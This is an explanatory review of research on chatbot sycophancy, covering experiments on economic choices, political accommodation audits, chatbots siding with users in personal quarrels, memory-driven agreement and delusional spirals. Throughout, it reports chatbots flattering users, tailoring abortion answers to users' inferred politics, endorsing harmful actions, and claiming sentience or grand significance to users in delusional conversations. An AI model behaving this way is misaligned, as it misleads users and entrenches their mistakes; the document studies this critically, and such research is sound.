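These links within the conversations are only correlations, and people can influence what a chatbot tells them. Someone who keeps insisting on their view will probably hear more arguments for it and change their choice less, even if the arguments have no effect. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked at how the chatbot replied to the ready-made opening messages, before people could steer the conversation. Choices still converged less in decisions where the first reply was more supportive. The comparison between people randomly assigned to the default or agreeing chatbot is stronger evidence, because their behaviour couldn't have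 determined which one they got.

The chats also gave people a few more minutes to think, which could have made them more moderate. Conlon and Schwardmann found no link between the length of a chat and convergence, but nearly all the chats lasted about three minutes, so there was little variation to study. The agreeing chatbot is better evidence against this explanation, because it gave people just as much time and produced almost no convergence.

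It is still puzzling that advice slanted toward people's leanings moved them the other way. The advice contained fewer opposing arguments than supporting ones, and the opposing ones don't seem to have been more persuasive, so their strength doesn't easily explain the shift. The researchers' explanation is that people expect some flattery and discount it. Neutral facts, such as how a payment works, may also have contributed to the shift.

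Convergence is clearly good when people move toward the right answer, as on a tax question. But there is no correct amount to give a stranger, so if everyone who asks a chatbot ends up giving a similar amount, they may just be adopting what the chatbot presents as reasonable.

### Is the default chatbot typical?

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies to check whether the default chatbot was unusually balanced. If it was, we could learn little from the result about the products people use. There were 60 messages, one for each way a person could lean in each of the 30 decisions. The models included several that powered leading products in September 2026, such as GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

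Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations. But 73.5% were less sycophantic than the default chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the agreeing one. Sycophancy also showed no upward trend among models released since 2024. The share of supporting considerations fell by 0.24 percentage points per release year, which is indistinguishable from no change.

This is good evidence that models don't get steadily more sycophantic in their first reply to an economic question. It may understate the differences between models, because the researchers scored replies with no recognisable consideration on either side as evenly balanced, and 27% of replies were like this. A comparison by release date would also miss a temporary change, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

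The comparison also doesn't cover what happens when a chatbot has information from earlier conversations with a user, because its models had only a single message to work from. Columbia Journalism Review reports on research at MIT and Penn State with 38 people, in which chatbots became more sycophantic when they had access to earlier conversations. The chatbots also adapted news updates to the user's political perspective.

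### From money to politics

In the May 2026 version of the paper, Conlon and Schwardmann wrote that AI advice "depolarizes" choices. In the October version, they write that choices "converge", which is a better description because the experiment had little to do with political polarization. Only one of the 30 decisions asked people to rate a government policy, a hypothetical one that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Neither Democrats nor Republicans have a well-known party position on it.

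People may be unusually willing to change their minds about such questions. Someone who has just read the rules of an investment game probably has a weak preference and much to learn, while someone who has argued about abortion for 20 years has heard most of the arguments and may have friends who share their view. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that agreement could have stronger effects when people's identities are at stake. Each decision also followed a single chat of at most four minutes, so we can't infer from the experiment what months of conversation would do.

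The closest political test is the gun control experiment by Rathje and colleagues, which detected no effect from the default chatbot. This is consistent with the results for economic decisions, but it is weaker evidence than a measured decrease.

### The Financial Times simulation

John Burn-Murdoch made a more optimistic claim about politics in the March 2026 *Financial Times* article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He argued that chatbots nudge people from extreme positions toward more moderate views, closer to those of experts. The article drew on the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of Americans' political opinions, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026).

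The people who changed their views in this analysis were simulated. James Rosen-Birch, a critic of the article, describes the method in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch used language models to simulate the users, gave half of them beliefs based on the survey data, and had them discuss politics with leading chatbots. Each user's new opinion was then a weighted average of their original opinion (80%) and the chatbot's reply (20%).

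Under this formula, a user always moves toward whatever the chatbot says. If a user is at 90 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the chatbot replies at 60, the user's new opinion is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60, or 84, which is more moderate. If the chatbot instead agrees with the user and replies at 95, the new opinion is 91. The analysis can therefore show whether chatbots' replies are more moderate than users' opinions, but it assumes that people respond to those replies.

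Rosen-Birch's main objection in UnHerd is that the 20% figure has no sound basis. Burn-Murdoch cited a study of how far chatbots can shift opinions, but those chatbots were trying to persuade people. An ordinary chatbot might have less influence, and some people might reject its answer altogether. Rosen-Birch also thinks Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy, which could make a chatbot's replies less moderate when the user has extreme views.

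Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, gives a commercial reason to expect AI to have a moderating effect. AI companies build their models first for lawyers, bankers and other professionals who need accurate answers, so the same models should give everyone else better information than a social media feed does. This argument is plausible for questions that evidence can settle, but less convincing for abortion, where people who agree on every fact can still disagree about the law.

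### Do current models agree with users' politics?

Chatbots often give moderate answers when they know nothing about the user. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers had six models write about 148,000 texts on 107 political issues and compared the texts with the parties' positions. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), most of the models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics. The exception was Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It deviated from the middle on migration, crime and gender.

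But a chatbot that gives a moderate answer to an anonymous question may answer a committed partisan differently. Even when the question is anonymous, the model may guess who is asking. To test for this, *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) asked six models to give their own answer and to predict which answer the person wanted to hear.

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six current models to test how their answers depend on the user's politics. The scripted users revealed their views over several messages, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?", and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the replies from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Timoneda counted a reply as a refusal to take a position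 if it described both sides without endorsing a view.

The models behaved very differently:

- **GPT-5.5** took a position in 93% of its replies. Its answers averaged as high as 8.40 for liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones.
- **Gemma 4**, made by Google, refused to take a position in all 900 of its replies.
- **Claude Opus 4.8** took a position in 35% of its replies to strongly conservative users and in only 3% of its replies to everyone else.
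- **Grok 4.3** refused 85% of the time. When it did answer, its average fell from about 4 for strongly liberal users to almost 0 for strongly conservative ones.
- **DeepSeek V4 Flash** refused 76% of the time. Its other answers averaged 0.09 for strongly conservative users and as much as 8.21 for more liberal ones.
- **Mistral Small 3.2** refused 78% of the time and otherwise gave liberal answers to everyone, though more so to liberals.

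Even when a model refused to answer, the conversation may not have been neutral. Timoneda also scored the models' reactions as users explained their views on abortion, before they asked the question. Every model leaned one way at some point. By the last of these messages, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones. Grok argued against strongly liberal users.

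A model can adapt to its users without pushing them further apart if its answers are more moderate than their views. Under the 80/20 formula from the *Financial Times*, a user at 1 on the abortion scale who hears GPT-5.5's average answer to strong conservatives moves to about 1.8, and a user at 9 who hears its most liberal average moves to about 8.9. The gap between them shrinks from 8 points to 7.1, mostly because the conservative moves. With the equivalent answers from DeepSeek, the conservative moves to 0.8, slightly further from the middle, and the gap stays at about 8. The earlier caveat about the formula's realism still applies, but the example shows that the outcome depends on how extreme the chatbot's answers are, as well as on whether they lean toward the user.

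How much a model accommodates users also depends on the topic. All six models accommodated users on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so those that stay neutral on abortion are evidently able to accommodate people. On climate change and Nazism, Timoneda found that five of the six gave every user firm answers, while Grok accommodated climate sceptics the most. Grok also changed between releases. On abortion, Grok 3 accommodated both liberal and conservative users, but Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives.

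## Does agreement make people less willing to acknowledge the other side?

An agreeing chatbot could make someone surer of their opinion without making them less fair to people who disagree. The best evidence on fairness comes from studies of personal conflicts. Cheng and colleagues found that people felt more in the right and were less willing to apologise after an AI took their side than after it told them they were wrong. But when Ibrahim and colleagues compared an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one, agreement didn't reduce perspective-taking or make people blame the other person more.

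No published experiment seems to have tested whether people can still state an opponent's case after AI has agreed with them.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying about having sent documents.

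The advice requests came with human answers from Reddit users or professional columnists. The researchers had GPT-4o sort every reply by whether it explicitly endorsed the user's action, explicitly disapproved of it, or did neither. Among replies that took a clear side, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models endorsed it 87% of the time on average, from 77% for a small Mistral model to 94% for DeepSeek-V3.

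The widely repeated claim that AI affirms users "49% more often" than people do refers to a gap in percentage points. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) explains that the figure combines a 48-point gap on the advice requests and a 51-point gap on the Reddit posts. Reading it as a ratio would imply that the models endorse users about 58% of the time, but their actual rate on the advice requests was more than double the human rate.

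These percentages leave out replies that took no clear side, which made up between 57% and 86% of each model's answers to the advice requests and 69% of the human answers. If we count every reply in the appendix to the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the models explicitly endorsed the user in about 25% of replies and people did in 12%. The gap was larger for explicit disapproval, which appeared in 19% of people's replies but only 3% of the models'.

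On r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The researchers chose posts where the top comment said yes, and told each model to judge the poster either at fault or not at fault. On average, the models judged the poster not at fault in 51% of cases. In one post, a group of people had left their rubbish hanging from a tree in a park with no bins. The top commenter pointed out that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the group's intention to clean up "commendable".

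The 51% figure could reflect poor judgment rather than favouritism, because a model that picked between the two verdicts at random would also clear about half of these users. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how often the models condemned people whom the community had cleared. When the models could answer freely, they endorsed the user more often, in 56% of the replies that took a side.

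In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University suggests the study may show only the minimum level of sycophancy. Calacci points to other research in which changing the pronouns or tone of a Reddit post could flip a model's verdict. But we would also expect verdicts to change this easily if the models were partly guessing.

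The models endorsed 47% of the harmful actions, again counting only replies that took a clear side. Counting all replies, they endorsed about 10%. GPT-5 avoided taking a clear side on 92% of these statements. No human responses were available for comparison, so we don't know how often people would have endorsed the same actions.

The researchers tested these models between March and August 2025, and they included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. All of the models are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the products people use today.

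Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human baseline in a July 2026 letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng argues that highly rated online comments may not reflect real social interactions, and that people are sycophantic too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). This seems right, since a close friend would probably be gentler about the rubbish in the tree than a stranger on Reddit.

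In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, the researchers accept that no single baseline is ideal, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose judgments from people with no stake in the conflict because users often expect AI to be detached. Judgments from paid online workers led to the same conclusion. They say it is an open question whether the judgments of friends and family would be closer to the chatbots' or further from them.

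### Three experiments on private quarrels

Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how agreement affects people. The age of the models matters less here because the researchers controlled what the replies said.

In the first two experiments, people imagined being one of four Reddit users whom the community had judged to be in the wrong. One was a man who told his parents about his wife's pregnancy at a Christmas gathering at his brother's house, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Some people read a GPT-4o reply that said he had done nothing wrong, while others read a reply in the same style that said he had been insensitive.

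In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers screened out 881 people who hadn't experienced something very similar to one of four examples, such as not inviting a sibling to a party. They told the agreeing chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both were supposed to be polite and empathetic.

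Afterwards, people rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how right or wrong their behaviour had been. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged these three answers to measure people's willingness to repair the conflict.

| Experiment | People | Difference in feeling "in the right" | Difference in willingness to repair |
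|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Each figure is the average after agreement minus the average after disapproval. Judging from the reported percentage changes, people in the live chats rated themselves about 5.2 after agreement and 4.2 after disapproval. This difference is medium-sized, with a Cohen's d of about 0.6 by a rough calculation from the margins of error. The difference in willingness to repair the conflict was smaller, with a d of about 0.26.

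The effects were clearly smaller when the conflict was real. People who read a few paragraphs about a stranger's Christmas have little except the AI's reply to base a judgment on, and the answer is more or less in that reply, whereas people who lived through a quarrel already have their own view of it. The live chat about real conflicts is therefore a better guide to what happens outside an experiment.

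The researchers also asked participants who had imagined being in a conflict to write a message to the other person, explaining why they were in the right or in the wrong. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one. This is more convincing than a rating because people had to put the admission into words. But they were writing as someone else, to a person who would never read the message, and the researchers had invited them to argue either side. The researchers did not measure whether people apologised in real life.

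Neglecting the other person's point of view might explain some of these effects. In the live chats, the agreeing chatbot mentioned the other person less often than the disapproving one did. According to the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, it raised that person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies. But this analysis was exploratory and covered only what the chatbots wrote. The researchers didn't report how well people understood the other person's perspective, so the analysis doesn't show that anyone overlooked it.

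Changing the replies' tone from machine-like to that of a close friend, with openings like "Hey there", made no detectable difference to people's judgments. Telling people that a human had written the reply made no difference either, even though they trusted the supposed human more. The replies also had a similar effect across age groups, personalities and levels of experience with AI.

The more objective people thought the adviser was, the more agreement strengthened their feeling of being right and reduced their willingness to make amends. This fits the theory that people are safer when they recognise flattery. But the researchers didn't control how objective the adviser seemed, and people may call advice objective because they have already accepted it.

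Stanford University says people found the agreeing and disapproving chatbots equally objective, and suggests they couldn't tell when a chatbot was being too agreeable. The preprint's evidence for this is thin. Cheng and colleagues counted how many people brought up objectivity in their written comments, and only 7% did with the agreeing chatbot and 8% with the disapproving one.

Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told the university that sycophancy makes users "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". "Self-centered" is a fair description of the results, but "morally dogmatic" goes further than the experiments do. People judged only one conflict each, and someone can be too easy on themselves about a party invitation without becoming rigid about morality in general.

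### Agreement, or the absence of criticism?

The live chats produced a difference of about one point between the two groups. Because there was no neutral group, we can't tell how much of that difference came from agreement and how much from disapproval.

In an earlier, longer experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of an agreeing chatbot became less satisfied with their social lives. They wondered whether the chatbot had turned users against the people they were in conflict with, so they ran a preregistered study with 1,099 people that compared agreeing and neutral chatbots in conflict scenarios. After a single conversation, people who used the agreeing chatbot didn't blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than people who used the neutral one.

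This result appears only in a footnote, but the study was large. If the researchers divided people evenly between two chatbots, they had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of d = 0.17. They would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as either of those in the live chats. Both teams built their chatbots on GPT-4o, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain the difference.

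The most likely explanation is the comparison group. Being told that your behaviour was morally unacceptable could easily make you reconsider it, while being told that it was fine may not change your view much. The same team's results for certainty fit this, since certainty differed between the agreeing and challenging chatbots but not between the agreeing and neutral ones.

Cheng and colleagues point out, though, that people often take neutral replies as approval. If that happened in the study of 1,099 people, both groups felt that the chatbot was on their side, and the comparison understates the effect of agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues did check that people noticed the difference between their chatbots. In another of their studies, with 391 people, the agreeing chatbot scored higher than the neutral one for giving people confidence and clarity about what to do next (d = 0.39). So agreement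 has some effect that neutral replies don't, even if it doesn't make people less fair.

The two teams also measured different things. People can feel more in the right about their own behaviour without blaming the other person more. For example, someone who skipped a sibling's invitation might think the choice was reasonable and still understand why the sibling was hurt. They would score high on feeling right and low on willingness to apologise, with no loss of perspective-taking. Both studies could therefore be correct even if the comparison groups had been identical.

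It is also unclear whether people judged their real conflicts better after agreement or after disapproval. In the imagined conflicts, Reddit users had found the person at fault, so agreement moved people away from the view of outsiders. But for the live chats, the researchers chose ambiguous conflicts in which either person might have a reasonable case. A chatbot that condemns everyone in such conflicts will be wrong about many of them, as will one that approves of everyone. Some people who refused to apologise after the chatbot agreed with them may have been right to refuse, and some who offered to apologise after it disapproved may have done nothing wrong.

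The contrast with disapproval still matters because people face a similar choice in real life. When the researchers had standard versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 continue the conversations from the experiment, the models endorsed users about as often as the agreeing chatbot did. The test was imperfect because the models could see what the experimental chatbots had already said. But it suggests that someone who took a quarrel to ChatGPT in 2025, instead of to a blunt friend who would have told them they were wrong, missed criticism that would have changed their mind. Neither study had a group that thought the quarrel over alone, so we don't know whether people would have been better off doing that.

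### What people lose when nobody objects

Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, discusses the friend's side of this comparison in the commentary *In defense of social friction* (2026), which *Science* published alongside the experiments. Perry argues that friction between people, meaning the awkward moments when someone tells us that we hurt them or misread a situation, is how "relationships deepen and moral understanding develops" (quoted in the newsletter Relational AI).

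Perry told Scientific American that this kind of feedback feels bad but teaches us something, and that people who get distorted feedback will become worse at dealing with others. Myra Cheng, the study's lead author, similarly worries that people will lose the skills they need for difficult social situations.

Perry's claim is about learning over years, so one conversation can't test it. Someone whom a chatbot wrongly excuses may still hear the truth from their sister the next day. For Perry's fear to come true, chatbots would have to replace such conversations or make people ignore them.

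There is some evidence that talking to an agreeing chatbot might replace some conversations with other people. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal situation with an agreeing or a neutral chatbot, and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the agreeing chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (d = 0.26) and expected it to take more effort to make the other person understand (d = 0.18). Both effects are small, and the researchers didn't check whether people went on to have the conversation. If people do skip such conversations, agreement could leave them less exposed to the other side even if their attitude toward it doesn't change.

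As Meng's point about human sycophancy suggests, someone whose friends always take their side loses very little pushback by replacing them with a chatbot. People who have at least one honest critic lose the most if they stop asking that person for advice.

### From quarrels to politics

Stubbornly refusing to apologise and being politically closed-minded both involve hearing one side of a story and treating it as the whole story. But quarrels and political disagreements differ in several ways that could make the effect of agreement larger or smaller.

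In a personal quarrel, the chatbot has only the user's account. If a user forgets to mention that their sibling had flown home for the party, the chatbot can't bring it up. By contrast, the arguments for and against gun control are public, and any large model has been trained on thousands of versions of them. A chatbot is therefore much better able to present the other side's case in a political dispute than in a personal one, if its makers want it to. Users are also more likely to come across the other side's political arguments elsewhere.

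Political opinions are usually older and more settled than someone's view of a recent quarrel, so they should be harder to change. But admitting fault in a quarrel is unpleasant, because the person has to think less well of themselves and perhaps apologize. Granting that political opponents have some good reasons is easier, since nobody has to change their vote. People may therefore be more eager for an excuse not to acknowledge the other side in a quarrel than in a political debate.

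Chatbots also behave differently in the two settings. The 2025 models rarely told users that they had behaved badly, whereas several of the six newer models Timoneda tested usually refused to take a position on abortion.

Moral disagreement falls somewhere in between. The Reddit users were asking a moral question, but it was about their own conduct, which most people have a motive to excuse. Someone deciding whether euthanasia should be legal usually isn't judging their own conduct. The experiments also included only Americans and focused on fairly minor conflicts. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI chatbots reinforce users’ misconceptions by agreeing with them too readily*, Mikel Galar of the Public University of Navarra calls the evidence solid but would like to see the research repeated with more varied people and situations.

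A direct test would have people argue for the other side after a chatbot had agreed with them. The nearest experiment, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), had people talk to a chatbot that supported or opposed their view before a discussion with other people. Those whose chatbot opposed them changed their opinions more. But changing an opinion and being able to explain the other side's reasons can each happen without the other.

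Researchers could test the effect of agreement directly by randomly assigning people to an agreeing chatbot, a neutral one or none, and then having them argue against their own side. They could use the task from Gamba and colleagues, who rewarded people for convincing judges that they really held the position they were arguing for. They would also need to ask participants whether their opponents have good reasons, because Brand and colleagues found that people who imitate the other side well don't always think it does.

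A short conversation with a chatbot that agrees with them probably wouldn't make people less able to state the other side's case, since they wouldn't forget what they already know in ten minutes. It seems more likely to make them less willing to give that case any credit. Testing this would require a comparison group without a chatbot, because people would learn some of their opponents' arguments from a neutral chatbot.

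## Does the effect grow as conversations continue?

Most chatbot experiments so far measured people within minutes of a single conversation, so their results are consistent with very different outcomes over months of use. Suppose an experiment finds that one chat makes people 3 points more extreme on a scale from 0 to 100, and suppose every later chat would add another 3. If none of the shift fades, 12 chats would take someone from 60 to 96. If half of the accumulated shift fades between chats, because they forget some of the arguments or a friend disagrees with them, they would never go above 66. If all of it fades, they would start each chat back at 60.

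In the main experiment on repeated agreement, people did not become more certain or less humble over three weeks. But some chatbots agree more once they have information about a user, and a small number of people have developed delusions during very long conversations. Researchers don't know to what extent the chatbots caused these delusions.

### Three weeks of personal advice

Ibrahim and colleagues recruited a sample of 1,400 Americans that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and 1,364 took part. The researchers randomly assigned them to an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. They asked people with a chatbot to have 12 conversations of at least seven turns each over three weeks. People without one only answered surveys at the start and end.

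For each conversation, people chose from 16 topics, all involving something potentially unwise they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers wanted situations in which uncritical approval could do harm.

Between the first and twelfth conversations, people with the agreeing chatbot stayed about as certain of their views or became slightly less certain. If the effects of agreement add up, their certainty should have risen. They were also never detectably more certain than people with the neutral chatbot. Several other outcomes didn't change over the conversations either.

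| Outcome | Agreeing chatbot compared with neutral (d) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | No detectable difference |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | No detectable difference |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | 0.11 | Higher, but not significantly |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No detectable difference |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No detectable difference |
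| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | Lower |
| Preference for advice from the chatbot over close friends and family | 0.19 | Higher |

The result for self-ratings seems to conflict with Rathje and colleagues, who found that agreeing chatbots made people think they were better than average. The effect may fade. Rathje and colleagues measured it right after a single chat, while Ibrahim and colleagues compared surveys from before and after the three weeks. The comparison groups also differed, since the control group in the earlier experiments talked about pets rather than discussing the same problem with a neutral chatbot. People who have spent three weeks discussing their own questionable decisions may also not feel superior, even if the chatbot approved of every decision.

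A small effect is still possible. Based on a rough calculation from the reported p-value, the true effect on "better than average" ratings could be anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.17. The humility result has a different weakness. It comes from the kind of questionnaire that Brand and colleagues distrust.

The flat certainty ratings are good evidence that being agreed with a dozen times doesn't make people more certain in general, but weaker evidence about what happens when a chatbot supports the same belief a dozen times. With 16 topics to choose from, many people probably discussed a different problem each time, so their certainty about any one of them had little chance to build up. The researchers also reset the chatbot's memory after each conversation, so it couldn't refer back to what it had already endorsed. Because the topics were personal, the experiment doesn't show whether three weeks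 of agreement would make political views more extreme.

People's ratings of how understood they felt did rise over the three weeks, more for the agreeing chatbot than for the neutral one. By contrast, the preference for the chatbot's advice appeared early and persisted.

People who used the agreeing chatbot were also less satisfied with their real social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends and family. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points in the agreeing group. This smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

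Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so this result needs a replication. The researchers also report it only in comparison with the neutral chatbot, which might itself have made people slightly more satisfied. If the effect is real, it fits Perry's worry about people losing honest feedback. But people who used the agreeing chatbot spent as much time with others as everyone else did, so they probably heard about as much disagreement as before.

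### Biases that grow with repetition

Other research shows that an AI's influence can build up quickly. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot report experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time.

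The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it answered "sad" 65% of the time. The model exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When the right answer is unclear, a model can improve its score by choosing the more common one. In an extreme test, the researchers trained the model on random answers, 53% of which were "sad", and it classified every set as "sad".

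Another 50 people then judged 300 sets of faces. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer and decided whether to change their own. The share of "sad" answers they gave before seeing the model's rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks, when there was almost no effect to detect, to 61.4% in the last.

This didn't happen when people saw answers from other people, who were less biased than the model. People also trusted the model more, changing their answers in 33% of cases when it disagreed with them, compared with 11% when another person did. When the researchers presented the model as a person, the bias still grew, but only to 55.3%.

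However, the model pulled everyone toward "sad", whatever they had said, so people with different habits would have ended up closer together in a shared mistake. An agreeing chatbot instead pulls people in whichever direction they already lean. As with the number puzzle, people also had no stake in the answer.

When the model gave the same answer as they had, people changed their answers only 0.3% of the time. In a separate experiment, people who could change their answers without seeing anyone else's did so 4% of the time. Agreement seems to have prevented most of the changes people would otherwise have made, which is a small but direct sign that it might make them less open to reconsidering.

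The experiments also raise doubts about whether users learn to correct for a biased AI. In another task, people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right, with help from an accurate algorithm, a biased one and a noisy one. They said the accurate algorithm had influenced them most, but the biased one had influenced them just as much. Conlon and Schwardmann's model assumes people know roughly how much flattery to expect, but these participants underestimated the biased algorithm's effect on them even though they had experienced its bias directly.

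Repeated interaction can also help people. Those who used the accurate algorithm became more accurate in their own estimates, and in a follow-up experiment the improvement grew over five blocks.

### Chatbots that know their users

The amount of agreement may also change in real use. In the MIT and Penn State study mentioned earlier, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American students spent two weeks asking a chatbot whatever they normally would, sending an average of 90 messages each.

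The researchers then gave five models ten requests for advice, adapted from Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be at fault. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. Each model answered with no background information, with a student's whole conversation history, or with a short profile drawn from that history. The profiles resemble the few details about each user that consumer chatbots store in memory.

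| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with full history (percentage points) | Change with profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

In three of the models, a short profile increased agreement much more than the full history it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise replies, which came with the profile, may matter more than the information about the user. If so, a company could reduce the agreement by changing the instruction while keeping the memory.

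Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user. When the researchers filled the models' context with unrelated conversations, Gemini became 9 points more sycophantic and Llama 15 points. The Llama figures are less reliable than the others because the researchers had to discard many histories that made the model produce gibberish.

The researchers also asked two of the models to explain policies on ten political topics, with and without a student's history. Students then rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views. The history made no significant difference overall. It raised the ratings only when the model could infer the student's politics, and then by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. GPT 4.1 Mini guessed the politics of 71% of students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. A chatbot therefore has much more to mirror if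 someone has complained to it about the government than if they have only used it for statistics homework.

The researchers compared replies with and without background information but didn't track them over time, so the results don't show that agreement rises from week to week. The models date from 2025, and the newest, GPT 5.1, showed no significant increase.

The study also didn't test whether the extra agreement changed anyone's beliefs. Dana Calacci, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* that we don't yet know the benefits or risks of long interactions with AI that resembles its user. The three-week experiment can't settle this because its chatbots had no memory. To find out, researchers would need to give people agreeing chatbots, with and without memory, and have them discuss the same belief several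 times.

### What happens in delusional conversations

Some long conversations turn into delusional spirals, like those of Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks. Psychiatrists define delusions as beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence, so a delusion combines great certainty with a closed mind. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that AI has harmed them, has documented almost 300 cases. News reports link serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

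In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 users. Some users came through the Human Line Project, and others answered a public call or heard about the study from journalists. About half the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. One user moved from supposed discoveries in maths and physics to trying to found a church.

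A language model labelled the messages, and it matched the majority of human raters about 78% of the time on a sample of 560. It found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%. The researchers put the share of chatbot messages with some form of sycophancy at more than 70% in one part of the paper and more than 80% in another.

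The sycophancy figure has no comparison group, so we don't know how often the same chatbots would have behaved this way with people who never developed delusions. The definition of sycophancy is also broad enough to include restating what the user said to show understanding, which the chatbots did in 36.3% of their messages and which good teachers also do. The claims of grand significance are more worrying, because a chatbot that says a user's idea is worth billions gives the user a false reason to believe in it.

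When either the person or the AI expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply attached may both talk longer and express more affection.

### Who influences whom?

In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), Mehta, Moore and colleagues used the same 19 users' logs to ask whether the chatbots only echoed the users or also influenced them. They labelled each message as delusional or not, and built a model in which every delusional message makes later ones more likely. The model includes four such effects: the user's on the chatbot, the chatbot's on the user, and each one's on its own later messages.

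The model measures influence in log-odds, where adding 0.69 doubles the odds that a message is delusional. A message starts with an influence of β, which shrinks with each turn at a rate of λ. After k turns, the influence that remains is

β × e^(−λk).

A user's influence on the chatbot starts at 5.68 (β) and decays at a rate of 1.51 per turn (λ), so it falls to 0.06 after three turns. The chatbot's influence on the user starts much lower but fades more slowly.

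| Influence | At the start (β) | Turns until half is gone | After three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.42 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.56 |

A model with all four routes fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. But on average, the largest influence was the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This added 1.09 to the log-odds, roughly tripling the odds of another delusional message. The chatbot's influence on the user added 0.38, raising the odds by a little under half.

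This makes sense because a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Once it has endorsed a theory of faster-than-light travel, that endorsement becomes part of the text it continues from. A conversation can therefore get worse even if the user's behaviour doesn't change. Tests that examine only a chatbot's first reply, like Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of 102 models, can't detect this. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after it has already said something delusional.

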